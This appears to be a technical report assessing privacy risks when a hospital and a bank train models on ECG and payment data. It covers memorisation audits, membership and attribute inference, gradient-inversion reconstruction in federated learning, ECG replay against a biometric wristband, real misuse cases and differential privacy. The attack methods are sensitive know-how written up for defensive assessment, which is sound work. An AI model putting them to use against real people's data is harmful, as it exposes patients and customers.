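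The six tests therefore confirmed no case in which the model had memorised a patient. Ghassemi, the study's senior researcher, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that a leak matters little if an attacker must first know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, since such an attacker already has protected data. This is a good reason to report how much information each attack requires. But a leak could still matter to an attacker who already has some of a patient's data. For example, an insurer might hold 50 codes from one hospital and want to know about a diagnosis made at another.

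### Training patients and strangers

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and added a comparison with patients outside the training data. They ran each test on both groups. When the model had to reproduce codes 401 to 500 of a patient's history from up to 400 earlier codes, its accuracy rose with more context in both groups and was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients.

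They then tested whether the model would reveal depression. They prompted it with the shortest opening of each patient's history that identified the patient uniquely, and generated 20 continuations per patient. At the best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had the diagnosis, 16.8% for patients outside the training data who had it, and 11.0% for training patients who never had it. An outsider who saw depression in a continuation would therefore learn very little about whether the patient had it. The test could have missed some leaks, because the prompts were short and about a third of the patients received their first depression code more than 1,000 codes into their history.

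The researchers' most sensitive test used canaries, which are artificial items that a tester adds to training data to look for later. They trained a separate copy of the model on histories that each ended with a random label, A or B. Because the labels were random, the model could do better than guessing only by memorising them. The AUC for identifying the right label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for patients outside the training data, so the model had memorised something, but very weakly. It assigned a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one training patient, and to the wrong label for another. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

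The bank could train a test copy of its model on customers' histories with random labels attached. This training should repeat each payment as often as the real training does, including repeats caused by overlapping sequences. Regular spending also produces near copies. Most forecasting models that Yang and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of having learned a series from near copies of it, but two versions of Google's TimesFM did after 40 exposures. The evidence was that they fit the series better, not that they reproduced it.

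Some evidence also comes from location data, which resemble payment histories. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, reports that memorising individuals made the models less accurate on new data and made unseen parts of a person's behaviour easier to extract. Reducing memorisation may therefore improve both accuracy and privacy.

### Sensitive facts about people in the training data

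Attribute inference means using a model and part of someone's record to work out a missing fact. An outsider who sees only the bank's scores could try each possible income for a customer and keep the one that makes the model most confident in an outcome the outsider already knows. Statisticians do something similar without a model when they fill in missing survey answers, which they call imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared the two on Texas hospital records. Each method picked the 100 patients it considered most likely to be Hispanic, and these are the shares it got right:

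| Similar records the outsider already had | Imputation | Model's outputs | Model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model's parameters barely helped an outsider who had plenty of similar data, but it doubled the success rate for one who had only 50 records. This matters if the hospital plans to let partners download its encoder.

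Much of this gain came from patterns the model had learned about patients in general, and the same inference works on people outside the training data, including a model's new users. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this inference, because removing one patient from the training data would barely change those patterns. To find out whether someone's participation exposed them, a tester again needs to compare people in the training data with people outside it.

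Domingo-Ferrer also objects that if several people in the training data match what an outsider knows but have different incomes, the outsider can't tell which income is the target's. This uncertainty protects people better in simple tables than in time series, where a few dozen events often match only one person.

Taleb and colleagues tested attribute inference on models that fill gaps in electricity readings. They trained the models on 30 days of half-hourly readings from each London household. The membership test described earlier, which compares the target model's error with a reference model's, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.77 for models trained from scratch and 0.85 to 0.90 for fine-tuned ones. These figures also include a model trained on readings from commercial and public buildings. The target model's error alone gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.55.

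The researchers then hid 12 hours of a household's readings, had the model fill the gap and looked for peaks in the result. A peak can show which appliance someone used and when they were at home. Predicted and real peaks matched if they were no more than an hour apart. To measure ordinary prediction, the researchers repeated the test with identical models trained on other households:

| Model | Peaks found | Peaks found without training on the household | Predictions correct | Predictions correct without training on the household |
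|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 87% | 48% | 75% | 40% |
| SAITS | 90% | 55% | 78% | 43% |
| iTransformer | 92% | 57% | 80% | 45% |

These gaps are large, but the researchers tested only series on which the membership test had succeeded. That test selects series that the target model fills in better than a reference model does, so the selection itself produced some of the gap. The results probably describe the most exposed households rather than typical ones.

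An outsider can also combine the two attacks by running the membership test on the part of a series they hold, then looking for peaks in the rest only if the test suggests that the model trained on that household. For the quarter of series with the strongest membership signal, the share of correct predictions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

The test used no health or bank data, but a masked ECG encoder also learns by filling gaps. If the hospital shared the decoder along with the encoder, a partner with part of a patient's recording could try to restore the rest. The hospital should run this attack on both patients in the training data and patients outside it, without selecting only easy targets.

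### Rebuilding data from training updates

In federated learning, a hospital sends the server gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. Take a model with one linear layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a number called the bias. If it trains on one example, with input x, target y and squared error, then:

prediction: ŷ = w·x + b

bias gradient: g = 2(ŷ − y)

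weight gradients: G = 2(ŷ − y)x = g·x

The server can therefore divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the input was 2, 3, 1. The server also knows the parameters, so it can recover the target. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.15, the prediction was 1.25. A bias gradient of 0.5 means the prediction was 0.25 too high, so the target was 1.00. The division fails only if the prediction was exactly right, because the gradients are then all zero.

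Training on a batch averages the gradients of several examples. Suppose a second example has the input 4, 1, 5 and the same prediction error as the first. Dividing the averaged gradients then gives 3, 2, 3, which is neither input. Simple division also fails on deeper models, so attackers usually start with an invented series, calculate the gradients it would produce, and adjust the series until its gradients match the real ones.

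*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to forecasting models. The attack penalises invented series that don't repeat from day to day or that stray far from a straight-line trend. It also trains a second model on similar data to estimate the range each value should fall in. When a batch contains one example and the model ends in a fully connected layer, the attack calculates the target directly, much as in the example above.

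The attacker is a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. It needs:

- the model's design, parameters and training settings;
- the gradients from one client, after a single training step on a single batch;
- other data that resemble the client's.

The researchers used three electricity datasets and one on air quality. They measured error on a scale from 0, a perfect reconstruction, to 2. If the true value is 10 and the reconstruction is 11, the error is about 0.095. On one electricity dataset, with a day of readings as input, the next day as the target and one example per batch, the errors were:

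| Forecasting model | Error in the input | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.000002 | 0.0000008 |
| Simple convolutional | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Temporal convolutional, with dropout | 0.097 | 0.007 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a model during training, which makes the attack harder. An older attack had already recovered the data from the fully connected model almost exactly, so the main advance was on the other two models.

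Larger batches weakened the attack. With four examples per batch, the input error on the temporal convolutional model was 0.515 without the extra penalties and 0.124 with the best combination of them. The researchers chose that combination by comparing reconstructions with the real data. An attacker would have to choose it using other data and might do worse.

The attack also failed to recover details from a model built entirely from gated recurrent units, which process a series one step at a time and discard information as they go. It still recovered the general trend. When the model instead ended in a fully connected layer, the attack could recover the target.

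Changing the gradients before sending them stopped TS-Inverse in some cases but didn't always protect the data. The researchers compared it with Learning to Invert, an older attack that trains a network to turn gradients directly into data. These are the input errors on the fully connected model:

| Change to the gradients | TS-Inverse | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.069 |
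| Remove some values | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| Add random noise | 0.593 | 0.222 |
| Send only plus or minus signs | 1.049 | 0.324 |

A hospital that tested the noise it adds to gradients only against TS-Inverse would overestimate its protection. The older attack did better on noisy or compressed gradients because its network trained on gradients altered in the same way and could learn to compensate.

Large batches may not prevent recovery either. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report an attack that exactly recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The attacker only observed an honestly trained network and needed one round of updates. They tested images and tabular data, so the rate may differ for ECGs, but their results make batch size a poor defence to rely on.

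If other hospitals join the training, the server could try such attacks on each hospital's updates, unless secure aggregation lets it see only their sum. The attacks may work differently here than in these experiments, because a contrastive encoder compares windows with each other and so can't train on a batch of one, and because a hospital may take many training steps before it sends an update. The hospital should therefore simulate its own training plan and run several attacks on the resulting updates. It should also check whether each reconstructed ECG is closer to the real patient's recording than to other patients' recordings, because an attack can produce a realistic heartbeat without recovering anyone's data.

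## Judging what misuse could follow

An AUC of 0.9 shows how well an attack works, but the harm depends on who would want the information, what else they would need, what they could do with it and whether the person could recover. Suppose the bank finds that its embeddings predict which customers are pregnant. An advertiser that receives embeddings without names would still have to link each one to a person. A lender already knows whose embedding it has, because it sent in that applicant's payments. It could reject applicants who may soon go on parental leave, and they might never learn why. The bank should worry much more about giving these embeddings to lenders, although the AUC is the same in both cases.

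### Passwords and heartbeats

People cannot change the shape of their heartbeat or make an employer forget a diagnosis, whereas a customer can change a stolen password in a minute and a bank can replace a card number within days.

In *Broken Hearted* (2017), Eberz, Patané and colleagues tested whether a thief could use someone's heart recording to fool the Nymi Band, a wristband that checks the wearer's ECG and can then unlock a computer. In experiments involving 41 people, they played recordings into the band's electrodes using a signal generator, a computer's sound card or an ordinary audio player. Recordings made on the band itself fooled it 81% of the time. Recordings from other devices, such as a medical monitor, worked 43% of the time, or 62% after software reshaped them to look like the band's own signal. A real thief would also need the victim's wristband and phone.

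Sources disagree about how long a stolen ECG recording stays useful. Eberz and colleagues call ECG signals "relatively immutable". *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) cites studies in which recognition became much less accurate when the recordings were days to years apart, and the Boston researchers also found older ECGs harder to match. *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (2026) cites many other studies as evidence that part of the signal is stable enough to identify people. A stolen recording probably becomes less useful with age, but the patient cannot speed that up. The hospital should assume that a leaked ECG could still identify some patients years later.

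### Inference about people whose data a model is given

A model can also reveal facts about people who were never in its training data. When a lender sends an applicant's payments to the bank's model, the output may reflect patterns the model learned from other customers. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) calls it a "predictive privacy harm" when statistical associations reveal something a person has not disclosed.

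Researchers have measured how well such predictions work on several kinds of data. *LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025) used card transactions from clients of the Russian bank Sberbank. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,248 US customers, using only whether each had ever bought from each of 1,619 product categories. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Sensori, which was trained on movement recordings from Britain and China and tested on people in those countries and the US. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues at Apple, 2025) combined activity data from watches and phones with the watch's optical pulse signal.

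| Data | Study | Trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | Fadeev and colleagues | Gender | AUC 0.90 |
| | | Age group | 67% correct |
| Amazon purchases | Berke and colleagues | Gender | AUC 0.89–0.91 |
| | | Smoker in the household | AUC 0.73 |
| | | Diabetes in the household | AUC 0.61 |
| Wrist movement | Wang, McGagh and colleagues | Sex | AUC 0.97–1.00 |
| | | Smoking | AUC 0.83–0.91 |
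| Watch and phone | Erturk and colleagues | Age | Wrong by 2.5 years on average |
| | | Sex | AUC 0.999 |
| | | Pregnancy | AUC 0.92 |
| | | Diabetes | AUC 0.83 |

The smoking predictions used age, sex and body mass index as well as wrist movement, so their accuracy can't be credited to movement alone. Some of Apple's activity measures come from formulas that include age and sex, so the model's inputs may already have contained some information about both. But the pulse signal alone gave an AUC of 0.997 for sex and an average error of 2.9 years for age, so those formulas probably explain little of the result.

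The diabetes figure for Amazon purchases is low partly because the survey asked about everyone in the household. Among people who lived alone and didn't share their account, it rose to 0.82. That figure is less certain because the full test group contained only about 100 people from households with diabetes, and this subgroup must have contained fewer.

Simple methods can predict gender and age from payments almost as well as a large model. When Fadeev and colleagues gave a standard classifier only summary statistics, such as average payment sizes, its AUC for gender was 0.88, and it predicted age group with 63% accuracy. A lender that already has an applicant's payments could make these predictions without the bank's help. The bank should measure how much its embeddings improve on predictions from such statistics, since that is the extra risk from sharing them.

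Movement data can help detect health conditions, as well as reveal sex and smoking. Adding Sensori's embeddings to basic facts such as age, sex and smoking improved the detection of 52 of 102 health conditions. The AUC rose by 0.22 for Parkinson's disease and by 0.20 for bipolar disorder. Sensori's parameters are public, so anyone with a day of suitable recordings can produce the embeddings.

These embeddings may also help to identify people. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, two days from the same person typically scored 0.94 and days from different people 0.61. The researchers trained the model to produce this difference, but did not test whether it could pick out one person among many. In the US health survey discussed earlier, an older method matched only 5.9% of adults from hip movement alone, and newer methods may match more.

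Some models predict what a person will do next. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a model on the records of about 100,000 bank clients in roughly two hours on one graphics processor. It predicted whether a client would make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the following month, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.92 for five kinds. Nobody had to label examples of those transactions. The trained model is public, so an outsider with similar records could make such forecasts with little effort.

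Other traits are much harder to predict. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief that any data can reveal any sensitive fact, and evidence from payments supports its argument. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* used two million spending records from 2,193 people to predict personality. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.15 with people's survey answers, so they explained about 2% of the variation. Evidence on mental illness is limited. A review by University College Dublin found that only four of 43 studies on money and mental illness used objective financial records. An assessor should therefore test whether a model can predict the specific traits that could cause harm if revealed, and shouldn't assume that a model which predicts gender well can also predict depression.

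### How harmless payments combine

Suppose 2% of a bank's customers are expecting a child. Three changes are each three times as common among them as among other customers: more visits to a pharmacy, fewer payments in bars and a first purchase at a furniture shop. If the changes are independent, the odds that a customer who shows all three is expecting a child are (2/98) × 3 × 3 × 3, or about 0.55, which is a probability of 36%. A fourth change of the same strength would raise it to 62%. No single change is strong evidence, and many customers show all of them for other reasons. In practice the changes are correlated, so the real probability would probably be lower.

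*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that finds purchases many people make, alone or in combination, and asks a language model what sort of person makes them. Baby formula, nappies and a crib bought around the same time suggest a recent birth far more strongly than any one of them. But for a purchase from a baby registry, the system suggested that a friend or relative of the buyer had just had a child. A careless user of such data could easily record the buyer as the parent.

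The researchers tested their approach on 3,781 Amazon customers who had answered a survey. A language model that read the full purchase histories predicted pregnancy with an AUC of 0.82 and a new child with an AUC of 0.79. Its AUCs for job loss, divorce and smoking were between 0.49 and 0.52, which is close to guessing. Berke and colleagues had obtained 0.73 for smoking from the same survey, using a classifier trained on people whose answers they knew. A weak result may therefore be due only to the tester's choice of method.

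A bank usually sees the shop and the amount but not the goods, so it can't tell that a customer bought nappies. In other ways it sees more than Amazon does. If a customer loses their job, the bank sees their salary stop, and over the next few months it may see overdraft fees and a payment from a pawnbroker. A major Japanese bank already uses a version of the system to profile tens of millions of users for marketing. The system uses the direction of each payment as well as the other party's name, because someone who pays a music school is probably a pupil or parent, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher. The developers left out sexual orientation on ethical grounds.

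In the best-known story about such inferences, the US retailer Target worked out from a teenage girl's shopping that she was pregnant, although she had never told the company. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* repeats the story as an example, but this 2012 anecdote doesn't show how often Target was wrong about other customers.

### Fraud and extortion

Criminals have caused the clearest harm so far with stolen records, which they could read without a model. Researchers have carried out membership inference, reconstruction and heartbeat forgery, but there appears to be no public case of a criminal using any of these against a patient or bank customer.

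Transaction histories help a fraudster pose as the victim's bank. A caller who can name last Tuesday's payment to a garage is more convincing than one who knows only the customer's name. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customer data, including account balances and transaction histories. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, which didn't require a learned model.

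A model could help fraudsters choose victims. *Financial Behavior Might Help Diagnose Dementia Early* reports on a study of 16,742 customers of a UK bank who had lost the capacity to manage their money, and about 50,000 who had not. Those who had lost capacity spent less on travel and hobbies, reset their PINs more often and lost more cards. According to *Banking behaviour can flag up early cognitive decline*, differences appeared up to ten years before anyone formally stepped in. A thief with the bank's records could draw up a list of targets from the same signs that the bank could use to protect vulnerable customers. However, these are average differences between groups, so they don't show how reliably anyone could pick out an individual.

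Extortion depends on how badly someone wants to keep a fact private. In 2018 a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. Two years later he demanded about €370,000 from the company. When it refused, he began publishing records and wrote to the patients. According to The Independent, he asked each for €200 or €500, and about 20 paid. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* says more than 24,000 people reported receiving demands. The hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, denied the charges, but his conviction is now final.

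If 20 patients paid the blackmailer €500 each, he made €10,000, but that is a very poor measure of the harm. Therapy notes appeared online, and many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. They could not make those notes private again, whether they paid or not.

The hacker in the Vastaamo case had the therapists' notes and used no learned model. Such notes are much more persuasive than a statistical guess. An extortionist who knew only that the hospital's encoder had probably been trained on someone's ECG would have a weaker threat, though it might still work on a clinic patient who had hidden an inherited disease from an employer. The hospital should therefore treat theft of its stored records as the more serious extortion risk, and should not let work on the model distract from protecting those records.

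### Stalking and control by someone close

An abusive partner, parent or carer often has access and knowledge that a stranger lacks. They may know the phone's passcode, share a bank account or have set up the victim's watch. They also know enough about the victim's life to interpret small changes, such as a payment to a solicitor or a train ticket to a sister's town. A re-identification test is almost no help in assessing this danger, because the abuser already knows whose data it is.

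Abuse through a bank account can also require no model, only the account number. In 2020 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found that, over three months, more than 8,000 customers had received possibly abusive messages in payment descriptions, often with deposits of less than a dollar.

Models could add to this danger by drawing conclusions that the abuser would otherwise miss. A hypothetical app that predicted pregnancy from watch data as well as Apple's model does could alert a controlling partner before the woman had decided whether to tell him. Sending the prediction to a shared phone or account would be enough to cause this harm, even if the app leaked nothing.

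Recovery is also harder than after a theft by a stranger, because changing a password may alert and provoke the abuser. The bank and the monitor maker should therefore check who can see scores and alerts on shared accounts, and whether someone can cut off another person's access without the app sending a notification.

### Insurance, credit and employment

An insurer or lender can harm people by using data or predictions for a purpose those people didn't expect, without attacking anything. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of failing to tell customers that a scoring model could cut their credit limits because of where they used their cards, including at marriage counsellors, pawnshops and bars. The model played a direct part in this case, and it worked as the company intended.

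In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors had collected drivers' locations and driving habits, sometimes every few seconds, and sold them without proper consent. Insurers then used reports based on the data to set prices and refuse cover. None of this required a model to leak its training data. A life insurer could use heart monitor data in the same way if the monitor's maker sold it readings or scores.

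There appears to be no equally well-documented case of an employer using heart signals or payment histories against its staff. But an employer with a wellness scheme could run Sensori on employees' movement data to look for signs of illness, if it had the raw recordings.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each seem acceptable. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional cancer survivor whose country lets her withhold her past illness from insurers. She agrees to let a chatbot remember their conversations and tells it that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The researchers argue that each step is lawful and that a review of any single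 company would miss the problem.

The hospital and the bank should check their own plans for such chains. The bank might lawfully give a lender an embedding for fraud checks. If the lender kept it and later used it to set interest rates, a customer could pay more because of a pattern that resembled illness. It is hard to see how she could dispute the embedding as she could a wrong payment on her record, because it is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret.

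A customer the model wrongly identifies as pregnant can lose a loan just as easily as one who is pregnant. An assessment that counts only correct inferences therefore leaves out everyone whom false inferences could harm.

### Are membership attacks too demanding to matter?

Membership inference has the longest research literature of the attacks in these tests, but no known victims so far. Sceptics such as Domingo-Ferrer think real attackers would rarely find it worthwhile. The tests described above require data and computation, and many of their positive results can be wrong.

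The most important objection to concerns about membership inference is that the attacker needs a copy of the target's data. Someone who has a patient's ECG can run a diagnostic model on it, and may learn about kidney or liver disease without knowing whether the patient's data trained the hospital's encoder. Someone who has a customer's full payment history probably knows which bank it came from. Learning that a person's data was used in training is useful to an attacker only if it reveals something they couldn't learn more easily from the data they already have.

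One reply is that attacks are coming to require fewer resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked published X-ray models and Taleb and colleagues attacked electricity models, each using a single reference model, although the X-ray attack was weak. Some patients in the Knolle study remained exposed to an attacker who had only part of their record.

A stronger reply is that membership discloses a diagnosis for the clinic's patients, although for most patients it shows only that they attended the hospital. Some people with an inherited heart disease have normal-looking ECGs, so an insurer could learn something from membership that the recording does not show.

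Suppose a life insurer has suitable heart recordings from 10,000 applicants, 15 of whom attend the hospital's clinic for inherited heart disease. A test that found all 15 at a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 100 other people. Only 13% of the flags would be correct, but a flagged applicant would still be about 87 times as likely as the average applicant to attend the clinic. An insurer that cared only about its costs might refuse everyone flagged, including the roughly 100 people who do not attend the clinic.

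The sceptics' case is therefore strong for the bank's three million customers and for most of the hospital's 80,000 patients with ordinary ECGs, but weak for the 150 clinic patients. The hospital should do most of its membership testing on that group, or train the shared encoder without their recordings. The bank would do better to focus on what its scores and embeddings reveal about the people whose payment records lenders send in.

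## Choosing protections for data preparation and training

The surest way to stop the hospital's encoder from revealing its 150 clinic patients is to train it without their recordings. The encoder would then perform worse on inherited heart disease, which may matter little to a maker of heart monitors but a great deal to a university that studies the condition. Other protections involve similar trade-offs. Few come with a mathematical guarantee, so for most the hospital can only measure how well they work.

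### Changes to the data

The easiest protections remove data the model doesn't need. The bank's records of each payment include card, device and account numbers. A fraud model has to recognise a payment from an unfamiliar device, but it doesn't need the device's number if the bank supplies a flag showing whether the customer has used that device before. With only that flag, the bank couldn't detect one device making payments from fifty accounts unless it added a second flag for that.

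The fields stored with a body signal may identify people better than the signal does, as the six demographic facts did in the US activity survey. Removing income and country of birth would probably reduce a heart model's accuracy only slightly, but removing age and sex would reduce it more because they affect what a normal ECG looks like.

Shortening histories gives an outsider fewer events to match. But a model trained on six months of payments can't learn which ones recur every year, and it may miss slow changes such as the fall in spending that can precede dementia. The bank can measure this loss by training on 6, 12 and 24 months of data and comparing how much fraud each model catches.

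Making times coarser by keeping one value per interval discards more data when values are recorded more often. In *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks in Clinical Time Series*, Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler (2025) trained models to forecast intensive-care patients' measurements, keeping only the first value of each measurement in each hour. This discarded about 18% of the data points from one hospital, but 83% of those in a larger collection where staff and machines recorded values more often.

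Coarsening also gives limited protection. In the credit-card study, ten purchases were still enough to single out more than 80% of people after heavy coarsening. Knolle and colleagues found highly exposed patients in ECGs with only 100 samples per second, a fifth of the rate in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Rounding payment amounts can also remove detail that helps the bank detect fraud.

Removing exact duplicates makes memorisation less likely and has almost no drawback, because a second copy gives the model nothing new to learn. Overlapping windows are partial duplicates. If the hospital started a new window every ten seconds instead of every five, the model would train on each heartbeat once per pass instead of twice. It would also train on fewer starting positions, which might reduce accuracy slightly. Near-copies in payment data are harder to remove, because the model must train on repeated rent payments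 to learn that rent is regular.

### Splitting data by person

Keeping all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set stops the developer from choosing the model that memorises most, though it doesn't make a model leak less. The accuracy score will usually be lower, but closer to how the model performs on people whose data it wasn't trained on.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, show that a mixed split can be misleading. They trained 200 models on each of four datasets, each model on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, and tested the models on the patients' later records. Models that had trained on a patient were more accurate than models that hadn't if the patient's health was unchanged, but were more likely to miss a new condition.

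In some cases, training on a patient's old records changed the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points, and some effects appeared in ECGs taken over 25 years later. The average effect was small, and the researchers simulated the missed diagnoses rather than observing them in a clinic. But the results suggest that memorisation can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model, so reducing it may make diagnosis safer as well as more private.

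The choice of model can also reduce memorisation with little loss of diagnostic performance. On emergency-department records, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network both had a diagnostic AUC of about 0.83. Training on a patient's earlier visits significantly changed the random forest's predictions for 2.25% of later visits, but the neural network's for only 0.12%.

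### What differential privacy guarantees

The hospital can test whether these changes reduce leakage, but a better attack might expose leakage that the test missed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mainly by Google researchers, explains that differential privacy sets a limit on leakage that also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet.

Private training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training process M has pure differential privacy with a given epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

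Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Now let S be all the models that would lead a membership test to flag the record. If D contains the record, the probability on the left is the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a membership test with a 0.1% false-positive rate can find at most 0.27% of members, however much computing power or outside knowledge the attacker has. If the attacker thought there was a 1% chance that a record was in the training data, a positive result could raise that to at most about 2.7%.

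The definition also works with D and D′ swapped, which limits the AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The limits weaken quickly as epsilon grows:

| Epsilon | Most members a test can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.993 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.99995 |

A differential privacy guarantee with an epsilon of 10 offers almost no formal protection. Real attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows, but the hospital would have to test that.

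### Private training, step by step

The usual method adds noise to ordinary training. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, whereas private training handles each example separately:

1. The program draws a random batch of B training examples.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each example.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
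4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every parameter, divides by B and updates the model.
5. It works out how much privacy the training has used so far, and stops before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

In symbols:

clipped gradient: ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

update: (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + noise) / B, where the noise has standard deviation σC

Suppose a model has two parameters and C is 1. An unusual ECG has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary ECG has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping therefore reduces the unusual ECG's influence from ten times that of the ordinary one to twice. If σ is 1, the noise added to each parameter is typically about as large as the longest gradient that clipping allows, which makes it hard to tell whether any one ECG was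 in the batch.

Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise on training. If 1,000 ECGs all push a parameter the same way, their gradients add up to hundreds, but the noise stays the same size. Larger models increase the effect because every parameter gets its own noise. In a model with 1.9 million parameters, the combined noise at each step has a length of about 1,400 (the square root of 1.9 million) when σ and C are 1, while the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out over time.

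Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so more passes through the data require more noise for the same epsilon. The bell-curve noise used here can't give the pure guarantee. It needs a small allowance, delta (δ), which changes the limit to TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. In their ECG experiments, Knolle and colleagues set delta to one divided by the number of training records.

The guarantee covers only the parts of the model that the developer trained this way. Fracarolli and colleagues added noise when they trained their forecasting model, but they had already trained its first layer without noise on the same kind of data. They acknowledge that the whole system therefore had no useful guarantee. If the hospital started from a public encoder trained on other people's ECGs, its training would still give its own patients the full guarantee but would give those other people none.

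### Records and people

So far, D and D′ have differed by one record. If a patient has ten ECGs in the training data, removing the patient removes ten records, and each can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. With an epsilon of 1, the factor for the patient can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the upper bound on the share of members a test can find is then 2,200%, which is no limit because the share can't exceed 100%.

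*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that record-level protection can fail to prevent leaks when one person's examples are related, as neighbouring heartbeats are. For patients with ten ECGs, the hospital could reach a person-level epsilon of 1 by setting the record-level epsilon to 0.1. For a day-long recording with 17,279 windows, the record-level epsilon would have to be about 0.00006. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) says that general conversions like these usually overestimate the privacy loss. But even with an exact calculation, protecting someone with K records requires K times as much Gaussian noise as protecting a single record.

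A better method is to clip each person's gradient instead of each record's. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes how to do this with emails. At each step, the program draws a batch of people and takes up to a fixed number of examples from each. It averages the gradients of each person's examples, clips the result and adds noise. The hospital could take 16 random windows per patient at each step, so a patient with 17,279 windows would have no more influence than one with a few.

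The hospital would lose some of the detail in its long recordings. Person-level noise also reduces accuracy more when there are few people. The 150 clinic patients can contribute at most 150 clipped gradients per step, so noise large enough to hide any one patient would also hide much of what the patients have in common. This is much less of a problem for the bank, which has three million customers, especially if it keeps one long history per customer instead of a separate sequence for each payment.

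Person-level protection also depends on knowing which records belong to the same person. Knolle and colleagues point out that protection is weaker for a patient with duplicate entries in the database, and may be weaker for a patient whose relatives have similar data. The bank has a similar problem with transfers between customers, which appear in both people's histories, so removing one customer's history would still leave a record of the payment in the other's.

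### Protected heart-signal models

Knolle and colleagues trained ECG and mammogram models with record-level protection at several values of epsilon to study individual patients' risk. Without protection, their ECG model had a diagnostic AUC of 0.916. Smaller values of epsilon reduced the risk to patients, as the theory predicts. But at an epsilon of 1, membership tests on some patients had a higher AUC than the record-level guarantee allows.

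The mathematics was correct, but the limit applied to a single record and many patients had several. No patient exceeded the limit at larger values of epsilon, where the limit is looser. The researchers conclude that removing the risk for everyone requires patient-level protection.

The memorisation study compared record-level and patient-level protection on two large ECG collections, using epsilons of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With record-level protection, training on a patient's earlier ECGs still changed the predictions for a substantial share of later ones, even at an epsilon of 1. With patient-level protection, it changed the predictions for only two later ECGs in the smaller collection, both at an epsilon of 1,000, and for none in the larger one.

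The low memorisation at an epsilon of 1,000 is only a measured result. An epsilon that large gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the formula can't explain why the models memorised so little. Clipping and a small amount of noise may be enough to stop the attacks and effects that researchers currently test for. For patient-level protection, the researchers also kept only each patient's most recent training ECG, which may have helped by giving the models less chance to learn what is particular to each patient.

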